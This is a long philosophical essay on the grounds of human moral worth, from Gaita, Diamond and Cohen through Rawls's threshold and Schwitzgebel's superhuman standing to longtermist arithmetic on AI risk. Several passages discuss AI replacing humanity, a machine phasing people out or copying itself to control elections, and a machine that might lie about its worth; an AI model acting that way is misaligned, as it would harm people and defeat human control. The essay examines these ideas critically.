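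M knows that the women are human and that they are in pain. According to Gaita, she can't see that their children are irreplaceable to them in the way that hers was to her. She treats their love as shallower than her own. If he is right, failing to see people as irreplaceable is a central part of racism, and humanism means correcting that failure, whereas the claim that humans are scaffolding would extend it to everyone.

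Gaita's account of human worth comes from his experience working on a psychiatric ward at seventeen. Some of the patients had been there for more than thirty years, and friends and relatives had stopped visiting many of them. Staff often treated them roughly. A few psychiatrists, whom Gaita admired, worked hard to improve conditions and spoke of the patients' inalienable dignity. When a nun came to the ward, the way she spoke to the patients, and even the way she held herself, made Gaita realise that he and the psychiatrists were condescending to the patients.

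Gaita says that the nun's behaviour revealed the patients as fully his equals, and that he could not witness it and doubt what it revealed. She didn't point to some remaining ability that the others had overlooked. She might have said that the patients were God's children. Gaita isn't religious and doesn't think the truth of what he saw depends on her theology, although he suspects that phrases such as "inalienable dignity" are weaker substitutes for the religious language of the sacred.

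A sceptic can object that tenderness proves nothing about its object, since a lonely man may speak just as gently to a chatbot that feels nothing. Gaita answers that people can criticise love as sentimental or deluded, but that the nun's love deserved neither criticism. That is hard to check from outside, and it wouldn't help someone who stood on the same ward and saw only a kind woman. The story is better evidence of what people already believe. Anyone who thinks the nun saw the patients more truly than the psychiatrists did can't consistently believe that human worth depends on being able to reason, work or enjoy life.

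### Diamond and the meaning of "human being"

In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), the American philosopher Cora Diamond points out that we don't eat amputated limbs or our dead, even when they have died in car accidents and the meat would be perfectly good. Singer's principle doesn't explain this refusal, because the dead have no interests that being eaten could harm. Most people would say they refuse because a person isn't something to eat, not because relatives might be upset.

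Diamond concludes that "human being" is more than a biological label to which people later attach moral rules. She thinks we learn what a human being is by naming babies, holding funerals and sitting at a table where we eat animals and not each other, so it is a mistake to look for a property of humans that makes it wrong to eat them. Diamond was a vegetarian, and she thought people could come to see animals as company or as fellow creatures. She objected to Singer's arguments because they leave out the understanding of human life that any such change would draw on.

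In a later essay, *The Importance of Being Human* (1991), she considers people with severe cognitive disabilities. A woman who will never learn to speak still has a human life to lead, and her disability is part of her fate, whereas a dog misses nothing by being unable to speak. On this view, we can respond to the woman with a sense of what we share, because any of us might have had her life.

People can learn terrible things from habits too. In slave societies, children learned from auctions and separate tables that some people were property. So Diamond can't treat the fact that a practice is established as proof that it is right. She can say that people criticise such practices by drawing on other practices, as when a novel about a slave mother makes readers see her grief as they would see their own.

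### Setiya's humanism and the case of Superman

Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that we have reason to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. He holds that being human is itself ethically relevant. On his view, people born with severe cognitive disabilities are equals whether or not they have, once had or will ever have some special capacity. Singer's orphaned baby therefore has a claim on the scientist that the monkey doesn't have.

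This form of humanism is about what humans owe one another, and it needn't deny worth to nonhumans. That matters because Shelly Kagan objected in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016) that Superman isn't human, since he comes from Krypton, but hardly anyone thinks his interests count for less. Kagan concluded that most people who seem to be speciesists really care about persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings of any species.

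A humanist can accept that Superman matters fully and say that there is more than one way to matter. Superman has a moral claim because he is a person, and the baby has one because she is human. But this form of humanism no longer sets humans above everyone else. If an artificial mind were a person in the same sense as Superman, it would have a claim too. Humanism would then give us a reason to look after humans, but not to regard the machine as inferior.

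### Why love doesn't trade up

A humanist still has to explain why one human being can't replace another, and why a better being can't replace all of them. Accounts of love help because it is more obvious that a loved person can't be replaced than that any moral principle rules out replacement.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), the philosopher David Velleman argues that love is an awareness of a person's worth that disarms the defences people usually keep up against one another, and so leaves the lover vulnerable to that person. On this view, Tom misdescribes his love if he says that he loves his wife for her wit. If her wit were the whole reason, he should be ready to leave her when he meets a wittier woman. Her wit and her walk make her worth visible to him, but her worth does not consist in them.

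Velleman identifies this worth with Kant's dignity. He thinks a person's dignity requires at least respect and can at most inspire love, so nobody has to love everyone. Because dignity has no equivalent, appreciating it properly means refusing to compare that person with anyone else, so a mother who calls each of her children special isn't contradicting herself or ranking them.

Tom loves his wife in particular, though every woman he passes in the street has the same dignity. Velleman's explanation is that people can see the worth of only a few others clearly enough to love them. Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), thinks the couple's shared history explains it better. An exact copy of Tom's wife would have her wit and her dignity but would not have nursed him through pneumonia. Kolodny's explanation is closer to the ordinary experience of love, but Velleman's also accounts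 for the worth of people whom nobody loves.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, extended the same thought from people to valuable things in general. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias in favour of existing value. Suppose someone could replace a good painting with a slightly better one, but only by destroying the first. A person who wants only to maximize value should accept. Cohen thought most of us would refuse, and would be right to, because we value the painting itself and not merely the amount of value it contains. The utilitarian idea of people as replaceable containers for welfare involves the mistake he had in mind.

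He distinguished two ways people become attached to things. He wouldn't have exchanged the old eraser he had used for decades for a new one. This was personal valuing, since the eraser mattered only because of its place in his life, and nobody else had reason to keep it. With particular valuing, someone cherishes a thing as the valuable thing it is, and others have reason to do so too. A visitor who has never seen a medieval chapel can regret its demolition, even if the architect's plans for the site are excellent.

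Other needs can outweigh Cohen's bias. If the chapel stood where a town urgently needed a hospital, he could agree to pull it down, though something would still have been lost. Nor does the bias protect unjust institutions such as slavery, which its defenders called an ancient institution. Cohen wanted to conserve valuable things, and age alone doesn't make an unjust institution valuable.

On this view, a successionist who proves that machines would be better than humans hasn't yet shown that anyone should make the exchange, because we have reasons to keep existing humans even if a substitute would be better. But Cohen's argument doesn't obviously apply to people who haven't been born, since they, like the machines, don't exist yet. A humanist can answer that humanity already exists and needs new people to survive, as a language needs new speakers. Welsh speakers who teach their children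 Welsh are keeping something they already have, even though the children are new. That seems a fair extension of Cohen's idea if the parents want children, but it gives nobody a duty to have them.

The bias would also protect artificial minds once they existed. If some of them were valuable, their owners couldn't simply delete them whenever a better model came out.

### Preferring a human future

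In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) bases her objection to AI replacing humans on this kind of attachment. She agrees with her opponents that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she prefers her own kind, and she compares this to her preference for her family. She wouldn't agree to sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask her to ignore that preference altogether.

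She could accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts chimpanzees evolving into humans with a case in which chimpanzees raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The llamas might be better than the chimpanzees in every way, but they would not be the chimpanzees' future. She also doesn't treat the stages of gradual change as scaffolding: "I value my children independently from their capacity to produce grandchildren."

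Panickssery says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. That may explain the preference, but it can't justify it. One reader replied that he too had a hardwired preference, for hurting people who oppose him, and that he worked hard to suppress it. This is a good objection, but people can examine their impulses and keep only some of them. A man who thinks carefully about his wish to hurt his rivals has reasons to resist it, since acting on it would harm them and probably him. When he thinks carefully about his love for his sister, he usually finds no such reason.

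In the discussion that followed, Panickssery said she expects strangers to share her wishes that people be free to prefer their own families and that the species continue, though she doesn't expect them to prefer her family to theirs. This gives her view a political basis that doesn't require settling what is valuable, but that basis depends on what people want. Another reader imagined that most humans might one day decide that having an unenhanced child was a form of abuse. Parents who disagreed would then need a right that the majority had to respect, and a widely shared preference couldn't give them one.

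For now, the preference has supporters across American politics. On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit critical of how large technology companies develop AI, held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Speakers included the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. They gave different reasons for putting humans first. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, said that God gave humans dominion over the planet, and that technology is a tool for people, who aren't supposed to be tools for AI apps. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, came close to Kant's words. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* quotes her as saying that "humans are not means to artificial ends" and that "we are ends in ourselves."

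Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, relied on shared humanity. Recalling the Cold War, he said that people may be Americans, Soviets or Chinese "but we are still human". He appealed to the planet and air we all share and to everyone's love for their children, in the part of his speech that Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) quotes. He was using loyalty to the species to counter loyalty to a nation, and species loyalty has its best record when used this way.

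Much of what the speakers asked for doesn't depend on any of these reasons. Casar wanted to ban AI systems too powerful for humans to control, and Trahan wanted independent evaluators to examine the most advanced models. Someone who thought humans and machines mattered equally could support both proposals, since an uncontrolled system might be bad for everybody.

The Future of Life Institute's own statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), goes further. It dates from a meeting in New Orleans that January, opposes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships, and warns that an influential fringe advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Panickssery would separate altering humanity from replacing it. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she had become her own distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each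 step and endorse it. Her attachment to humanity gives her a reason to refuse replacement, but it doesn't settle how much humans can change before they lose everything she was attached to.

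## Whether any ground covers every human and survives superior minds

If humans matter because of something they can do, such as reason about right and wrong, then humans who can't do it, such as newborns, seem to be worth less. And if worth grows with the ability, a future machine, which might reason about right and wrong far better than any adult, would seem to be worth more than any human.

Most people want a principle that ranks humans above other animals because of their mental abilities, but ranks all humans equally however much those abilities differ. If a woman outranks a bonobo because she reasons better, a more gifted woman seems to outrank her for the same reason, and a superintelligence would outrank them both. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this difficulty the Singer Problem, because Peter Singer raised it.

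### Humans who lack the ability

The argument from marginal cases challenges any ground meant to cover every human, and it is also a problem for Rachels's moral individualism. If an ability such as reasoning gives humans a higher status than other animals, humans who lack it don't have that status. Most people insist that they do, so they have to give up the idea that the ability is what matters. Someone who is surer about the ability than about equality can conclude instead that some humans have a lower status. The choice has practical consequences. Scientists have used many chimpanzees and other primates in painful and often fatal experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* points out that scientists are not permitted to put a cognitively disabled person through a dangerous experiment that won't help him, even if he understands it no better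 than a chimpanzee would.

Some philosophers say they are more confident that all humans are equals than they are in any argument against it. That may be a good reason to believe in equality, but it doesn't explain why humans are equal. Confidence can also be misplaced, as it was when slave owners ranked some people above others.

It is also unclear how many people the argument concerns. Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities can reason well enough to have full moral status. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, sees no reason to assume that any human falls below that threshold. The philosopher Jeff McMahan answers that the relevant abilities develop gradually before and after birth, so some people probably stopped developing before they acquired them. He may well be right, but a doctor couldn't use his argument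 to identify those people, and a patient who never speaks may still understand a good deal.

### What someone could become, or could have been

The simplest answer for newborns is that they will learn to reason. Joel Feinberg objected that having the potential to qualify for a right doesn't give someone that right now. A girl who may one day be president can't yet give orders to the army. Potential does matter in other ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Schools give extra lessons to children with musical promise, and a society that never taught its children enough to vote would wrong them. But these are reasons to help a child develop, and they don't apply to a man whose brain can't develop any further. A defender could say that he has potential too, since doctors might find a cure, but then so does a cat, since scientists might one day alter its brain enough for it to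 reason.

Matthew Liao proposed a different condition in 2010. He thinks having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for full moral status. Suppose an infection damaged a woman's brain before she was born. She will never make a moral choice, but she has the genes that normally build a brain capable of making one. On Liao's account, she has the same moral status as anyone else.

His account also gives full status to almost every human embryo. Anyone who accepts it and also defends abortion has to argue that a woman may stop supporting the embryo with her body, whatever its status. The account is harder to apply when genes cause the disability, because someone must decide whether a man's genome lacks the basis for moral agency or contains it but something else blocks it. The genes also seem important only because of the abilities they usually produce. If they never produce those abilities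 in this man, it isn't obvious why having them should raise his status.

Shelly Kagan, who used Superman to argue against speciesism, answers with a view called modal personism. "Modal" means that it concerns what is possible. Kagan defines a person as a rational, self-aware being. A man who suffered brain damage as a baby could have been a person, whereas a mouse could not have been one without far greater changes. Kagan thinks this gives the man a higher moral status than the mouse. The view fits the common feeling that the man, unlike the mouse, has been terribly unlucky.

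The bioethicist David DeGrazia asks why bad luck should give anyone a higher moral status. Missing out on personhood may give the man a claim to sympathy or help, but it doesn't seem to justify a higher status. Kagan's answer would also become less useful if scientists learned to make chimpanzees as intelligent as humans, because every chimpanzee, even an untreated one, could then have been a person.

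### Belonging to a kind

A more traditional answer is that every human has full moral status because humans belong to a rational kind. The Catholic Church's definition of a person works this way. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly thinks that people must be able to justify their actions to any being of a kind that can normally judge reasons. This answer doesn't favour humans as such. If intelligent Martians existed, a Martian with a severe cognitive disability would also have full moral status, and healthy Martians would have to respect disabled humans.

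McMahan accuses this view of "moral alchemy" because it turns facts about some individuals into demands about how to treat others who are different. He imagines scientists enhancing some chimpanzees into "Superchimps" that can reason as well as humans. While Superchimps are few, reasoning isn't normal for chimpanzees. If they later outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, reasoning would become normal. Under this view, an ordinary chimpanzee in a distant forest would then gain a much higher status even though nothing about it had changed.

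A defender can answer that what is normal for a species doesn't depend on what most of its members can do, so humans would still be a rational kind if a disease left most of them unable to reason. But suppose the Superchimps became a separate species, and one of them was born with a disability that gave it exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. On the defender's view, it would have full status and the ordinary chimpanzee wouldn't, although both could do and feel the same things.

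Another question is why species is the kind that counts. In their chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Joseph Millum point out that every human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate. Most vertebrates can't reason about morality, so a disabled man would be worse off if he were judged as a vertebrate rather than as a human. Cora Diamond doesn't have to choose between biological kinds, because she doesn't treat "human being" as only a biological label.

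### Someone's child

Kittay bases full moral status on a relationship rather than an ability. Every human is some mother's child, and on her view this is enough. That includes orphans, who are still their parents' children. Unlike the other answers, hers also explains how a father who cares for his disabled daughter sees her. He sees her as his child rather than as someone who nearly became a person, and he thinks other people should recognise her as his child, just as he recognises theirs.

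A father has special duties to his own daughter, but it is harder to explain what strangers owe her. Moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason not to harm her. On a weaker version of the relational view, strangers need only respect her parents' duties, so she would lose much of her protection if her parents died or abandoned her. Other philosophers appeal to the kinship of all humans, which would give every human a reason to protect her. McMahan replies that intelligent, morally sensitive Martians would still have no such reason, because they aren't her kin.

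The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this limitation makes no practical difference now, since there are no Martians to deal with. The limitation would matter if an artificial mind gained power over people. Kittay could say that such a mind can see that the woman is someone's child and should respect her for it, whether or not it has parents of its own. But she would then need to explain how the relationship gives reasons to beings outside it. She also can't rely on affection alone, since many people love their dogs as much as they love their relatives.

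### Where this leaves the humans with the fewest abilities

McMahan thinks people should bring their treatment of animals and of severely disabled humans closer together, mainly by treating animals better, but he doesn't think raising the status of animals can close the whole gap. Some babies are born without the higher parts of the brain and will never be conscious. If it is seriously wrong to kill such a baby, he argues, it must also be seriously wrong to kill an animal that could never be conscious, a conclusion he finds unacceptable. For humans who are conscious but can't reason, even a slightly lower status would be alarming, because it might allow researchers to use them in experiments that are now legal only on animals.

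Part of this conclusion is avoidable. DeGrazia and Millum agree with Singer that comparable interests count equally, so a disabled man's toothache matters as much as a professor's. It is harder to establish that he also has rights that protect him when harming him would benefit many others. They base these rights on at least some awareness of oneself over time, and the strongest rights on seeing one's life as a story. They extend rights to certain other humans for separate reasons.

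Wolterstorff's answer, that God loves every human equally, includes the disabled man without any such extension, but only a believer can use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more practical approach of presuming that every human has full moral status, and perhaps never letting anyone overturn the presumption. People tend to underestimate what disabled people can understand, and mistakes here do terrible harm. Families and carers often report that the longer they spend with someone who seemed unable to communicate, the more they learn about what she likes and wants. Speaking to her as if she may answer can even help her develop the ability to answer.

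This is a strong reason for a hospital or a court to treat everyone as an equal. It is less satisfying as a theory of worth, because it depends on ignorance. A perfect test of mental ability would remove much of the presumption's purpose, and refusing protection to people who failed the test would count as progress.

### Rawls's circle

An account that bases moral status on an ability must explain why having more of that ability doesn't bring a higher status. John Rawls based equality on moral personality, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, or an idea of what makes life worth living. Because people have these capacities to different degrees, he said that equality depends only on having them to a sufficient degree, which is a "range property". Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Likewise, a saint with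 a superb sense of justice and a man with an adequate one count equally as moral persons.

Arneson thinks this only restates what Rawls needed to prove. Suppose a society ranked people by height and gave everyone over six feet the highest status. If being taller is better, a woman who is six foot six should outrank a man who is six foot one. The society could decide to ignore differences above six feet, but it would need a reason. Arneson thinks Rawls gives no good reason for ignoring differences in people's sense of justice.

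The lower edge of the range is also a problem. According to *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, many philosophers think it seems arbitrary to give one being full status but not another that has very slightly less of the same property. Arneson suggests there could be a wide grey area between beings that clearly aren't persons and beings that clearly are, so that the two groups differ a great deal. But this wouldn't show that differences among persons are unimportant. The most perceptive saint may be as far above the most unreflective villain as the villain is above a being that falls just short of personhood.

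One response is to base moral worth on an ability that doesn't come in degrees. Kant's ground, the capacity for rational agency, seems to meet this condition if it means just the ability to set goals, which a being either has or lacks. Arneson imagines a creature with this ability that sets only three goals in its life, one every ten years, and each is to have lunch. Hardly anyone would call it a person. People care about the ability to choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace and for good reasons, and some people are better at that than others. Even the ability to try hard to do the right thing varies with genes and upbringing.

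Ebert, in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, tentatively suggests consciousness as the ground instead, since a being either has experiences or has none. That would make all conscious humans equal, and no machine could outrank them by being more intelligent. It would also make them the equals of mice, a conclusion Singer would happily accept but most people wouldn't.

There is a better defence of Rawls's circle than the one Arneson attacks. Whether it makes sense to ignore differences above a line depends on what the line is for. Two drivers who pass their test get the same licence even if one made more mistakes, because the licence permits them to drive and both can do so safely. Better reasoners should get more dignity if it is a prize for good reasoning, but if dignity is the standing to make claims on others and to answer for one's own conduct, being able to do these things is enough.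 Korsgaard's comparison with citizenship supports this second reading. Arneson could still ask why some people's claims shouldn't count for more, but he would need a positive reason why they should, and being good at philosophy doesn't seem to be one.

Christiano (2014) ends with a similar choice. One option is that differences in rationality bring some differences in status. The other is that, above a threshold, they are like differences in natural talent, which call for some redistribution but don't affect anyone's status. He leans towards the second view but isn't entirely satisfied with either. If the second view is right, a machine that reasoned better than people may owe them some help but isn't entitled to rule them.

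### Refusing to look inside

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2011) offers another reason to ignore differences above the threshold. He argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", recognizing that they are agents without measuring the abilities that make them so. For example, if a polling official checked a voter's name but also tested how well she understood the budget, and gave her half a vote for a poor answer, she would have good reason to feel insulted, even if the test was accurate.

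In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) accepts that people's abilities differ. He claims there are moral reasons to base a person's status on whether she falls within the range, and not on where she falls within it.

Critics object that opacity respect would forbid ordinary judgements, such as those teachers make when marking essays or employers make when interviewing applicants. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing two versions of the view. In the first, only the state has to treat its citizens as opaque. In the second, individuals must also refrain from assessing one another's basic capacities for agency, and the state must ignore certain further abilities. A teacher can still tell a boy that his algebra is weak, because she is judging his work and not whether he counts as a full agent.

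Carter's argument is attractive because it explains why ranking people is insulting as well as inaccurate. But someone has to assess people's capacities to find out who is within the range. A doctor deciding whether a man with dementia can still manage his own affairs can't treat him as opaque. Carter can say that the doctor should look only as far as the question requires. But opacity doesn't protect a man who turns out to be below the range, and he has to rely on one of the answers to the argument from marginal cases.

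### Starting from the wrongs

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni tries to defend equality without appealing to any property that gives humans their worth. Galeotti (2018) calls his approach negative. Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are equals, then asks what makes violations of that equality wrong.

Guards in a prison camp may shave a woman's head, call her by a number and make her beg for permission to use the toilet. This causes her pain and also attacks her ability to hold on to a sense of who she is, which Sangiovanni calls an integral sense of self. He thinks that treating people as inferiors is wrong when it involves this kind of cruelty. We can see that the guards act wrongly without knowing how rational the woman is, or whether she is more rational than they are.

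The argument also applies to a being that really is superior. A machine that reasoned far better than the woman would be just as cruel as the guards if it treated her as they did. The view is weaker where there is no humiliation. A newborn has no settled sense of self to attack. A machine might also phase humanity out politely and painlessly, and anyone who thought this wrong would need an objection other than cruelty.

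### Whether any being could rank above humans

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the bioethicist Allen Buchanan considered this possibility for people whose abilities biotechnology had greatly improved. He thought that personhood works as a threshold, so enhanced people would be persons with better abilities but no higher status. Anyone who thinks they would have a higher status must explain what it is and which new ability brings it. Buchanan also argued that even if a higher status did exist, ordinary people would still be persons and keep the rights of persons. He saw a serious practical danger that enhanced people might wrongly believe their abilities entitled them to treat others as inferiors.

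The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more open to the idea. In *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), he describes three ways a being might come to matter more than humans do.

One way a superhuman being could outrank humans is by having much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and work. Nozick's utility monster is an example. Schwitzgebel points out that people don't apply this reasoning to one another. A moody woman who feels great joy and great misery doesn't deserve more consideration than her placid brother. If there is a level that is good enough for full status, humans and the superhuman being would both be above it and therefore equals. To rank higher, it would need so much more of the quality that the difference became one of kind. Alternatively, it could have the same formal status as humans but get more in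 practice because it had more at stake, as humans do when a utilitarian compares them with mice.

A being might also surpass humans in moral standing by having a quality that humans can't conceive. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't understand an ethical principle. Humans can do both, and some later being might have these abilities and a further quality, which Schwitzgebel calls Z. He admits that he can describe Z only in the abstract. Anyone who thinks that several things give a being moral standing has no clear reason to think that humans have all of them. But Z gives people no reason to step aside, because if a machine told us that it had Z, we couldn't tell whether it was right, mistaken or lying.

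The remaining route depends on how to count persons. Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some or all of them. If each person counts for one, it is unclear whether this mind counts for one, a hundred or something in between, and there may be no correct answer.

An artificial mind's ability to copy itself could have large effects even if nobody ranks above anyone else. Suppose a city has a million human voters and a single artificial citizen that makes nine million copies of itself. If every copy gets a vote, humans have a tenth of the votes. Each human's vote still counts as much as each copy's, but the machine can decide every election. The city could avoid this by giving all the copies one shared vote, without declaring that machines matter less. It would then have to decide what to do about copies that had lived apart for years and no longer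 agreed.

One reader of the essay argued that people kill wolves and mosquitoes that threaten them, so they may also destroy AI systems that threaten them, however clever or sensitive the systems are. That may be true, but it doesn't show that humans matter more than those systems. A man may defend himself against a neighbour who is his equal, so the right of self-defence doesn't depend on the attacker mattering less.

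### If machines meet the criteria

*Dignity as Answerability* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that basing human dignity on intelligence or self-control has already failed at the level of behaviour, because AI now matches or outperforms people in the settings where institutions measure those traits. According to the paper, AI lacks a self whose identity is tied to the norms it follows. A nurse who falsifies a patient's chart may no longer be able to think of herself as honest, whereas a program that does the same has only produced a false record. The paper doesn't claim that this attachment to norms makes humans nicer, since it has also produced rigidity and atrocities.

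It then criticises institutions that prefer AI to do the work while humans take the blame. For example, a hospital might let a program read its scans and discipline the radiologist who signed the reports. The paper concludes that under these conditions dignity is the burden of having to answer for what one does, "a position to occupy, not a property to claim", and can't mean being superior.

Grounding dignity in answerability has the advantage that no machine can take the position away from humans by performing better. A radiologist who uses a brilliant program is no less responsible for her own choices. But it is unjust to make her answer for the program's mistakes if she had no real chance to check its work, so the burden is a sign of dignity only when it is fair. Answerability may explain part of the dignity of adults, but like rationality, it leaves out newborns and people with the most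 severe cognitive disabilities, who can't answer for anything.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what would happen if machines met Rawls's criteria for being a person. In his later book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls treated the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good as necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so a machine that experienced nothing could in principle have both and would then be a person. They don't think current systems have these capacities or that later ones will acquire them by accident. Designers would probably have to build them in, and the system would have to last, because a person exercises them over a whole life.

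They consider four responses. People could add to Rawls's account a requirement that persons be able to feel, abandon the account, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept artificial persons and work out afresh what humans and machines would owe one another. They tentatively prefer the last. Humans and machines would differ in what they need to keep existing, what makes each of them the same individual over time, and why they cooperate. For instance, a right not to be switched off might mean little to a machine that could restart unharmed the next day.

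Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be a mistake to treat a reasoning machine as though only its pleasures and pains mattered, because people would object to being treated that way. That seems right about the machine. But if full membership requires Rawls's capacities, a machine that feels nothing could qualify while a woman with a radical cognitive disability, who can be frightened and comforted, would not. Rawls's criterion concerns political justice, so she could still have other moral claims. Even so, a society that admitted the machine and gave her a lesser place would be making a serious mistake. Its citizens would need to recognise that someone can have a claim on them because she can suffer, whether or not she can take part in politics.

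### Others counting too, and humans counting for less

None of this shows that humans would matter less if machines came to matter. When a new family moves to a village with one well, everyone else may have to use less water, but nobody has less right to drink. Artificial persons might likewise have claims to electricity, land or a share in government, and humans might have to give up some of what they now have, but humans would still be their equals.

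Humans would count for less than a machine only if its claims outweighed similar human claims because of what the machine is. Someone who believes that moral status rises with ability, with no threshold above which all have equal status, has to accept that this could happen. They also have to accept that a professor's life is worth more than a cleaner's, unless they can explain why only very large differences in ability affect status. Someone who accepts a threshold can recognize that other minds are above it without lowering anyone's status.

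Humans with a lower status would still matter, but that is less comforting than it sounds, because most people already believe the same about animals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark in a footnote that nobody really denies pigs are sentient, but "it doesn't do them much good". People facing a superior mind would want it to agree that their interests count, but they would also want rights that it couldn't set aside whenever it had more to gain than they had to lose.

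## Present people weighed against future lives and AI catastrophe

The interests of future people, like those of superior minds, might outweigh those of people alive now. Future people could outnumber the living by a hundred thousand to one, and each would be our equal. If AI might kill everyone, preventing that could matter so much for the future that the needs of today's poor and sick seem small by comparison. Whether future people's interests should take priority depends partly on the numbers and partly on whether someone who may never exist can have a claim on anybody.

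### The longtermist case

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave an early argument for it by estimating how much humanity loses by not having settled space yet. Bostrom supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star and that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars. On these figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with each second of delay, so a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to develop technology faster.

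Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring settlement forward by only years or decades. If humanity died out before then, it would lose all of that time. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

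In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare actual ways of spending money. Mosquito nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. For research and policy work on AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in one case out of a hundred. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.

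Their lowest estimate is that 10^14 people will live in the future, which assumes that humans stay on Earth for about a million years and never create conscious machines. A trillionth of that is 100, so $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as the nets do. On their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, it does as much good as saving a trillion lives. They conclude that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are best mainly because of their effects on the far future.

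On the lowest estimate, further searches for dangerous asteroids and spending on pandemic defences both do less good than nets. AI work still does more good than nets, but it has the weakest data. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence about its cost-effectiveness. They rely on their own cautious guesses and on experts, who tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent.

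Their larger numbers also give our species no special protection, because "human" in their usage includes any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Most of the future they want to protect might still happen if machines with good lives replaced us, as Barnett argued when he compared an AI takeover with an asteroid.

### One in a million and one in a hundred

About 8 billion people are alive now. If a policy lowers by one in a million the risk that they will all soon be killed, it saves 8,000 of them in expectation, meaning on average over many such cases. If 10^15 people will live in the future unless that catastrophe happens, the policy also saves a billion future lives in expectation.

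| Cut in extinction risk | Present lives saved | Future lives saved, if 10^15 would follow |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 1 billion |
| One in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 billion |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 billion |
| One in a hundred | 80 million | 10 trillion |

Suppose the policy costs $1 billion. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, the same money spent on bed nets would save 250,000 people. If the policy cuts the risk by one in a million, the nets save far more present people, and only future lives could justify choosing the policy. If it cuts the risk by one in a hundred, it saves 320 times as many present people as the nets in expectation, so the case for choosing it doesn't depend on future lives.

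Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. That amounts to an expected 80,000 present lives saved, fewer than malaria nets would save for the same money. But they deliberately assumed a low chance of catastrophe, 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the AI spending would save 800,000 present lives, far more than the nets. A donor who cares only about people alive today might therefore switch from nets to AI because of a change in a probability that nobody can measure.

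These calculations slightly overstate the case for the AI spending. If the catastrophe came in eighty years, most of today's adults would already be dead. Bostrom also estimated that sudden extinction would shorten the average living person's life by about forty years, and a small child who survives malaria usually has more than forty years left to live.

### Thorstad on the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that many estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. One mistake, he says, is confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in a particular period. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the average risk per century would have to be no more than about 1.4 in a million. A research grant might make this century a little safer,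 but it can't lower the risk in all the centuries that follow.

Another mistake is to ignore the other things that could kill us. Suppose humanity gets through the present danger from AI but then faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every later century. On average it will survive another 99 centuries. With ten billion people in each, that makes about a trillion future lives, a thousandth of the 10^15 in the table. A one-in-a-million cut in the present risk would then save about a million future lives instead of a billion.

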